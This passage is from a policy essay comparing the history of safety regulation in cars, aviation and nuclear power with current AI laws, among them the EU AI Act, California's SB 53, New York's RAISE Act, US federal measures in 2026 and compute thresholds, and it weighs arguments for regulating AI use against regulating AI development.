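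It is hard to say how much of this improvement regulation caused. The risk roughly halved every decade for fifty years, with no sudden drop to attribute to a particular law. Engines became more reliable, forecasts and radar improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, since passengers could choose a competitor. Certification was in place throughout, so there is no comparable period without it.

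Narrower rules are easier to judge. After the 1974 crash near Dulles, the FAA made airlines fit equipment that warns pilots when the ground is too close, and such crashes became much rarer. Comparing countries also helps. Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the most dangerous group of countries faced more than 30 times the risk of those in the safest group in 2018–22. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same certified designs, so most of the difference probably lies in maintenance, training, air traffic control and the supervision of airlines. But a country's income affects all of these, so not all of the gap comes from the rules.

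The FAA estimates costs and benefits for each major rule separately, so there is no total to compare with NHTSA's. Parents may hold a child under two on their laps on flights, although a child seat is safer in a crash. In 2005 the FAA declined to require child seats because it decided that doing so would increase deaths. Some families would drive rather than pay the extra fare, and driving is more dangerous.

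### Nuclear power

The argument about nuclear power is mostly about the same kind of substitution, with much more at stake. If safety rules make reactors too expensive to build, power companies burn coal or gas instead.

American reactors became much more expensive. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. In the United States, reactors started in 1972 cost roughly three times as much to build as those started in 1967, even among plants finished before the accident at Three Mile Island. The rules that followed the accident therefore can't have started the rise, though regulators had already been adding requirements. Costs rose much more slowly in other countries, and in South Korea they fell. South Korea also licenses its reactors, so licensing does not inevitably make each new reactor more expensive than the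 last.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the study used selective data and obscured the real cost of construction. Their objection to its use of "overnight" costs matters especially for judging regulation. These costs leave out interest, as if the company built the plant in a single night. A company that builds a plant with an overnight cost of $5 billion, spending an equal amount each year, all of it borrowed at 8%, owes about $5.9 billion at opening if construction takes five years and about $7.9 billion if it takes twelve. Much of the damage from a slow review or a change of rules halfway through construction comes from delay, which overnight costs don't capture.

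In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT broke down the costs of American nuclear plants. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor equipment, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and the researchers attribute only part of that increase to safety rules. Another cause was poor productivity, which in recent plants was up to 13 times worse than the industry had expected.

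These findings are evidence against regulation explaining nearly all of the increase, but they don't show exactly how much it explains. Some soft costs result from rules. If a new fire standard makes a company move cables it has already installed, the expense is recorded as extra labour, engineering and supervision. Better management would reduce that expense, as would applying the rule only to plants not yet under construction.

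The benefits are even harder to estimate, because the accidents that licensing is meant to prevent are so rare. Nuclear power's safety record is very good. Our World in Data, an Oxford research site, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal causes about 25, mostly from air pollution. The nuclear figure uses a fairly low estimate for Chernobyl. Assuming 4,000 eventual cancer deaths there and about 2,300 deaths linked to the evacuation at Fukushima, over roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, the rate would be about 0.06, still hundreds of times lower than coal's. Accidents also do economic damage, and in 2016 Japan's government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion.

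A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. By the same figures, generating that electricity from coal instead would cause roughly 200 extra deaths a year, and generating it from gas, at about 3 deaths per terawatt-hour, would cause around 20. The coal estimate comes from older European plants and would be lower for plants with modern filters.

Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima, and Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that burning more coal and gas in its place caused about 1,100 deaths a year. That was a political decision to close working plants, so it shows the harm of losing reactors, not the effect of strict licensing. In the United States, weak demand for electricity and high interest rates also led companies to cancel reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, so safety rules account for only some of the reactors never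 built. But coal is so much more dangerous than nuclear power that if the rules stopped even a modest share of those reactors, deaths from burning coal instead could outnumber the deaths that the strictest rules prevented.

### Use-based rules compared with product rules

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts worked faster than rules on how cars are built. They applied to every car on the road from the day they took effect, and American wearing rates tripled in three years. Product rules reach only new cars, so although every new car and light truck had electronic stability control by 2012, only about a fifth of those on the road did. But product rules can work without the driver's help. Energy-absorbing steering columns saved about 2,400 people in 2012, while seat-belt laws needed decades of fines and campaigns.

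Kahane's even split between vehicle technology and everything else does not separate the effects of the two kinds of rule. The vehicle technology half includes the lives saved by laws requiring people to wear seat belts, because the belt is part of the car. The other half includes the effects of drink-driving laws, together with those of better roads, better hospitals and an ageing population. No method could fairly divide the credit for belts between the two kinds of rule, since a law on wearing them would have achieved nothing in cars without belts.

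Countries that fly the same aircraft have different safety records, which suggests that supervising airlines and crews matters a great deal, but the difference doesn't measure how much certifying the designs contributes. Nuclear power has had too few serious accidents to compare the effects of reactor design rules and operator training statistically. None of these studies isolates the lives saved by a development-based rule, such as a reactor construction permit or an experimental certificate for a prototype aircraft.

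## Do today's AI laws govern use, products or development?

No major AI law in force at the end of 2026 requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. By contrast, reactor companies need a construction permit, and aircraft makers need an experimental certificate before a prototype flies. Most AI laws set conditions for putting a product on the market, or require developers to write a risk management plan and follow it. A few duties do apply during training.

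### The European Union's AI Act

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, many of the duties triggered by an AI system's purpose fall on the company that makes the system, before anyone has used it. The Act is known as a use-based law because it sorts systems by purpose, but the purpose serves mostly to determine which duties apply.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that are banned altogether, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases.

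Other purposes, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan, make a system "high-risk". The maker of CV-sorting software will have to manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records and make sure people can supervise the software. These are mainly product rules, because the maker must meet them before selling the software, though the duty to check training data also regulates development. For most high-risk purposes the maker certifies its own compliance, as American carmakers do. An employer that runs the software has duties governing its use, such as following the maker's instructions, assigning a trained person to oversee it and telling applicants about it.

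The newest of the nine bans distinguishes product, use and development rules unusually clearly. It covers AI that makes realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has a product rule that prohibits companies from selling a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. It also has a use rule that prohibits anyone from deliberately using any AI system to make such material. According to the preamble, the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical capability to generate or edit images, so there is no development rule.

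The Act as a whole also exempts most research. Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts AI built and put into service only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to try high-risk software on real job applicants before selling it generally has to send its testing plan to a national authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. Like California's permit for testing automated cars, this rule regulates development because the tests can affect outsiders.

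### General-purpose models in the AI Act

A purpose-based law is hard to apply to models like those behind ChatGPT, because their makers can't list every use in advance. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free open-weight models can be exempt from the documentation duties.

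Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", have further duties whether or not the models are open. They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft and attack.

These further duties are the closest the Act comes to regulating the development of frontier models. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) say that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities. The provider must assess systemic risks from then on. Before the run starts, the provider should estimate how much computing it will use. If the estimate is above the Act's threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it does not have to wait for a reply before training.

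This is hard to reconcile with the exemption for development before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act doesn't cover pre-training and applies only once a company deploys a model, externally or internally. One possible reading is that the early duties bind only companies that plan to put the model on the EU market, so a company training a model purely for research would have no such duties. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

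It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write its own research software may or may not meet that test.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the high-risk rules. These rules depend on technical standards that describe how to comply, and the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The American steamboat law of 1838 had a similar gap, because it required "sound" boilers without defining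 "sound". The EU, however, postponed its rules rather than enforce them without standards. The dates now in force are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers of general-purpose models; most of the Act's remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
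| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and the amendments mostly cosmetic, achieving little beyond delay. That is largely fair for stand-alone systems, whose makers face much the same duties 16 months later than planned. The amendments changed more for products. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, they took machinery out of the Act's direct reach and left the Commission to add any AI requirements through machinery law. They also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient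 no longer risks being classed as high-risk.

### California and New York

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which focused more on development than anything in the EU's Act. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and from 2026 it would have required yearly outside audits. But no official would have approved the plan, the training run or the model in advance, so the bill fell well short of the licensing that Congress imposed on reactors.

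Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said might give the public a false sense of security. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* quotes his warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether anyone would use the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

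Newsom's first reason supports covering more models, and his second supports paying more attention to use. Neither is an argument against state regulation, and he wrote that California might be justified in acting alone if Congress did nothing.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener, which has applied since January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a step back from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state a summary of each assessment of the risks from using models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish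 employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, SB 53 is a management standard. Much of it is development-based, since it covers how a company works before release and what it does with models it doesn't release. A developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety and doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model.

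New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

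### Federal policy on state laws

The federal government has tried to restrain state laws like these without passing one of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 would take a court ruling or an Act of Congress.

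In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked for such an Act. It recommended that states lose the power to regulate AI development but keep control over where data centres are built and continue to prosecute crimes that people commit with AI. Marar (2026) supports this light-touch approach in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* but calls the framework thin on details. The framework is the closest the federal government has come to adopting the view that governments should regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone, but it is a non-binding recommendation.

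Bills before Congress differ widely in what they would control. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a 300-page draft of a national framework, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would bar companies from releasing an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. This would be a product rule, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

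### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no compulsory licence. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it cited no existing statutory power and Congress had not passed a new law.

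On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, and American rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5. A company that serves the public online rarely knows its users' nationality, so such a ban can force it to cut off everyone. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

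Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company acted under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called the limited release the best way to reach wider access, but did not want it to "become the long-term default".

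An October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result is licensing in practice. Others had already argued this in June, including the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The argument doesn't depend on the wording of the order. If developers expect the government to pull a model it hasn't cleared, they will ask first, so in practice they need permission.

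Anthropic's case is weaker evidence for this than OpenAI's. Anthropic had already released its models, so the government's action was more like a recall, or the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, than the refusal of a licence. Governments can withdraw dangerous products without approving every product in advance. OpenAI's launch looks much more like pre-market approval, because the restriction came before general release. OpenAI agreed to the restriction, and Just Security expected the courts to stop any compulsory permit that lacked a basis in statute. But a lawsuit takes time, and OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models.

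Lawfare's description is right about the practical effect on the leading developers that summer, although two cases in one month don't establish how the government will treat every later model. The arrangement also lacks most of what makes aircraft and reactor licensing predictable. An aircraft maker and the FAA agree early on which rules a design must meet, whereas the administration reportedly finalised its AI framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

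Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a decision was about safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the withdrawal had more to do with a long feud between the administration and Anthropic, which had insisted on safeguards for military uses of Claude, than with safety. If the criteria were published, outsiders could at least check the decision against them.

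These federal measures controlled when a company could release a model and to whom, but none stopped a company from training one. In effect they were product rules combined with limits on who could use the model. A government can therefore have something close to licensing without regulating development in the narrower sense.

### China's registration system

China requires approval of some AI services before launch. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that this registration has become a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products can generate. It warns that American officials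 who vet models before release could gain similar leverage over developers.

A Chinese technical standard requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. These are performance standards for a product, and many of them concern political content rather than accidents. Other provisions regulate development by requiring lawful sources of training data. However, the 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they restrict unreleased models even less than the EU's Act does.

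The table sorts the main provisions by kind of rule. Some could go in more than one column. Rules on incident reports, for example, can apply to a model before or after its release.

| Law or policy | Use-based | Product | Development-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned practices; duties for organisations that run high-risk systems | Requirements for high-risk systems; documentation of general-purpose models | Risk assessment and security while training the most capable models; approval of some real-world tests |
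| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No major rules | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Safety plan, security and shutdown capability before training |
| SB 53 | No major rules | Public report on each new frontier model | Safety framework; reports on risks from internal use; protection for whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | No major rules | Public report on each new frontier model | Safety framework; incident reports |
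| US federal action since June 2026 | Limits on who may use some models | Government access before release; forced withdrawal | None |
| China's generative AI rules | Ban on using services to break the law | Security assessment and registration before public launch | Rules on training data |

### How compute thresholds work

Several of these laws need a way to pick out the most capable models, and they use a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the law applies. The number is fairly easy to estimate. For many language models it is roughly

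6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. Developers book the necessary computers months ahead, so they know before training whether they will cross a threshold. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is at that stage.

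The laws differ in where they set the number and what they count towards it.

| Law | Threshold | What counts | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | More than 10^25 operations | Pre-training, fine-tuning and most other computing that improves the model, including private synthetic data | The Commission can also designate models below the threshold |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
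| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Training, with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training also had to cost more than $100 million |

Falling computing costs would soon have made SB 1047's $100 million condition harder to meet than its condition of 10^26 operations. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At the 2029 price, a model would need about 3.2 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, so the cost condition would have more than tripled the effective threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but not the dollar threshold.

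A more basic problem is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in one year would need about a ninth of that two years later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. The sponsor of SB 53 had assumed that the same threshold would identify the companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on the most advanced models, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

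Whether SB 53 covers a model depends on how its training computation is counted. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law counts all training, from the first run to later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and as many again for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the law covers the model, even though pre-training alone would fall below the threshold.

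If Kaplan's figures include those later stages, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under SB 53, and the company does not have to publish a report when it releases one of them. Other parts of the law, such as whistleblower protection for employees, would still apply as long as Anthropic had trained at least one model above the threshold, because that makes it a frontier developer. SB 1047 would not have covered these models either, whatever they cost, because it required a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold.

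The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover any of these models that used more than 10^25 operations. Critics there say it is too low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. A threshold set too high misses models at the frontier, but lowering it too far burdens developers whose models are well behind.

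The EU has a better way of correcting such mistakes. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, passing the threshold only creates a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities match the most advanced ones, and can change the threshold itself. California's legislature acknowledged when it passed SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, but it would have to pass another law to cover them.

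Designation could matter most for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The EU's guidelines don't count the computing used to train the larger model, so a developer could train a huge model, keep it private and sell a small but very capable copy that stays below the threshold. The guidelines do count the computing used to generate private training data, including samples the developer throws away, but that may be a tiny fraction of what the larger model took to train.

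A law could instead define covered models by what they can do. An early version of SB 1047 also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause after industry pressure. But capability is difficult to measure. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing during the test. A law based on capability would have to specify how much computing testers should allow. Otherwise, a developer could keep a model below the limit by testing it with little computing.

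## Why do some argue that only the use of AI should be regulated?

Compute thresholds go out of date quickly, and some critics conclude that governments should regulate only what people do with AI models, not the models themselves. The AI researcher François Chollet took this view in a 2023 comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. Chollet wrote that AI itself needs regulating no more than databases or transistors do, and that caps on model size or computing power "won't age well".

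Some argue for regulating only the use of AI because it is a general-purpose technology, with many uses across the economy, like electricity or the computer. Most of these uses are harmless or beneficial. A rule on the model itself affects all of them, but a rule on the use of AI in lending affects only lending, and the officials who write it already understand banks.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared AI to electric motors in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter opposing California's SB 1047. The same motor could go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if motor makers had to pay whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. But the final version of SB 1047 would have made developers pay only if they had failed to take reasonable care. Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California's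 SB-1047*, replied that people take such liability for granted with cars, aeroplanes and medicine.

Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, made the fullest case for regulating only the use of AI. The firm invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain from light rules on building models. It also helped launch a $100 million political fund, according to *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical survey of the firm's investments.

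### Perault's historical examples

Perault names computers, internet protocols and hammers as technologies that governments regulated by use.

Chollet is right that no single American law governs how companies build computers. But a company can't sell a home computer in the United States unless it meets federal limits on radio interference, which is a rule about the product itself. The government has also restricted exports of computers above a set speed. In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop exceeded that limit, and the government raised it within months. The limit was similar to a compute threshold, and it became outdated, as Chollet would expect.

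Perault's best example is internet protocols, the shared rules for exchanging data. Congress did not tell engineers how to write the protocols for email or websites, though the Defense Department paid for the early work on TCP/IP, the protocol that carries internet traffic. Perault also credits a 1992 Act with helping the internet boom. One clause of that Act let the National Science Foundation support networks that carried more than research and education traffic, so the boom owed something to Congress loosening a rule on use.

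Early design choices can have lasting effects, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues from the history of the internet. The original email protocol had no way to check who had sent a message, and fraudsters still exploit that. A speaker on a16z's podcast, in a transcript by StationLM, calls it "a fairy tale" that anyone could have foreseen at the start of the internet how people would use and misuse social media. The difficulty of prediction is a good argument against detailed early rules, but a weaker one against looking for risks early, which the California report recommends.

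Hammers have no special law, but some other tools do. Since 1982, a US federal standard has required the blades of walk-behind lawnmowers to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the control.

Encryption is closer to AI than any of these, because it is software that both banks and criminals want. The US government restricted its export, proposed that every system include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, recount this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Courts and the executive branch later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case contradicts Perault's claim about how governments have regulated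 technology in the past, but it supports his view that they should regulate only its use.

The claim is wrong as a general history. Steamboat boilers, cars and aircraft had to meet product rules, and reactor companies needed permission to build. The FAA certifies aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, so Ng's motor has a counterpart that is itself regulated. If Perault limited the claim to research and testing, it would be true of boilers and cars but not of reactors or prototype aircraft. Rules on use can also discourage development, as Britain's Red Flag Act did by making it pointless to build a faster car.

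### Electricity or nuclear power

The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) compares AI to electricity. It argues that if a government in 1900 had set up a Department of Electricity to write one code for houses, telephones, toys and toasters, the job would have been hopelessly complex. Countries instead put wiring rules in their building codes and wrote separate safety standards for appliances. By contrast, the United States put the whole field of nuclear energy under the Atomic Energy Commission, and the article notes that many analysts blame this centralisation for the later slowdown in licensing new plants.

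The comparison with electricity is a good argument against a single agency for all uses of AI, but it doesn't support regulating use alone. A toaster standard is a product rule that the maker must meet before anyone uses the toaster. Applied to AI, the same approach would produce separate product rules for medical software, hiring software and so on, much like the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

Governments also regulated the supply of electricity. Fatal accidents led New York to make companies bury their power lines, according to *The Old AI* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022), a draft by two writers who stress that they are not historians. Most of the city's electricity was off for a short time in 1889 and 1890 during the work. In Britain, Parliament asked an engineers' society in 1882 for rules to prevent electrical fires. A frontier model is at least as much like the power network as like the current,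 because one company controls it and a fault can affect every customer.

Clarke and Cooke also found a reason to distrust rules that companies propose after an accident. Thomas Edison, whose firm sold direct current, used the deaths in New York to argue for banning alternating current, which his competitors sold. Neither type was inherently more dangerous, and burying the lines was the better remedy.

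### What makes a comparison fair

Four features of a technology matter most for deciding when the law should step in.

| Technology | Purposes | Cost of another copy | Ways of failing | Bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Few | A few dollars | Well known | A death |
| Car | One | Thousands of dollars | Mostly known | Several deaths |
| Airliner | One | Tens of millions of dollars or more | Mostly known, with surprises | Hundreds of deaths |
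| Reactor | One main purpose | Billions of dollars | Partly unknown when licensing began | Harm far beyond what the owner can pay |
| Frontier model | Very many | Almost nothing, for anyone who has the trained parameters | Partly unknown | Disputed, possibly mass casualties |

AI models have many purposes, which favours regulating their use. A regulator can crash-test a car because it knows what the car is for, but no single test shows whether a model is safe for both writing poems and running a laboratory. However, a regulator can test a model for one dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, without listing every other use.

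Both sides can point to how easily AI is copied. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, while AI has no such bottleneck. They expect rivals and open-weight models to match the best systems within months, so a restriction on release would gain little time and would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. But easy copying also weakens rules that apply after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from every computer that holds it, the way a carmaker can recall a car, so a check before release may be the last chance to act.

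It is hard to write a good product rule when the ways a product can fail are unknown. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argued in the firm's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that policymakers should first understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do without it. If 2% of would-be attackers succeed using a search engine and 3% succeed with a model, the marginal risk is one percentage point. But somebody has to measure it, and developers hold most of the evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that reducing this uncertainty is arguably the main job of frontier AI regulation for now.

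The severity of the worst case should matter most in choosing whether to regulate use or development. Learning from accidents is acceptable with hammers, and society learned a great deal from car accidents, though they killed many people. If one accident could kill thousands and bankrupt the company responsible, waiting for it is a poor way to learn, and under Shavell's theory liability would do little to prevent it. So the comparison with electricity suits most uses of AI, but the comparison with reactors becomes more relevant for any ability that could cause a disaster on that scale. People who disagree about regulating development often disagree about whether models have such abilities.

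### The same model in different jobs

Ng also argued that "safety is a property of applications", an idea he took from Narayanan and Kapoor. Their article *AI safety is not a model property*, in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails at all. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses are better defences.

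Safety engineers also tend to judge a system in its setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety, and uses "upstream" for properties of a model that don't depend on one application, such as an ability to evade human control.

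Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

Whether to refuse a type of request depends on how many honest users a refusal would turn away and how much harm it would prevent. If one in 10,000 requests for an email comes from a phisher, refusing them all turns away 9,999 honest people to stop one fraud. But if one in ten requests for nerve-agent instructions comes from a would-be poisoner, refusing them all turns away nine honest people and might prevent a massacre. The phishing example is therefore a poor guide to the most dangerous requests.

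The context argument is also mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents. It doesn't cover harm during testing, before a model has any customers.

### Defining a model

Rules on development are "hard to define, easy to loophole", according to the summary of a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode with Perault and Casado. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who don't favour regulating use alone, supply some of the best evidence for this. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047's compute threshold would almost certainly not have covered it. A legislator would also have to decide, they note, whether to count the computing used in a training run that fails and has to be restarted, and whether all the computing that customers use counts as training if a model keeps learning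 after release.

Governments already use different terms for the most advanced models. The EU uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", while a US executive order used "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the two terms are not synonyms. The Center for Data Innovation expects the definitions to diverge further unless Congress has a federal body develop a definition based on capabilities.

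A proposed ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, has an even vaguer target. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone could enforce such a ban without deciding, for example, whether it covers a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve a training program.

On the other side, CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes training compute as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, though it doesn't recommend relying on compute alone. A law can also cover companies based on their research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. Laws on use also depend on terms that are hard to define. The EU had to narrow its definition of "safety component", and any law on AI in hiring has to specify whether a spreadsheet that ranks applicants counts as AI. Vague definitions are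 a reason to draft laws carefully and update them often, whether they regulate development or use.

### Small firms

According to Pluribus News, Perault told state policymakers that rules aimed at models could cripple start-ups. He argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law and start-ups can't. If the cost of complying is fixed, it takes a larger share of a smaller company's budget. For example, $2 million a year is 20% of a $10 million budget but only 0.02% of a $10 billion one.

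The usual answer is to exempt small developers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* notes that SB 1047 placed duties only on the largest developers. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, defended it by pointing to its cost thresholds, including one of $10 million for fine-tuning a model, according to Fortune (2024). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would set duties by the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

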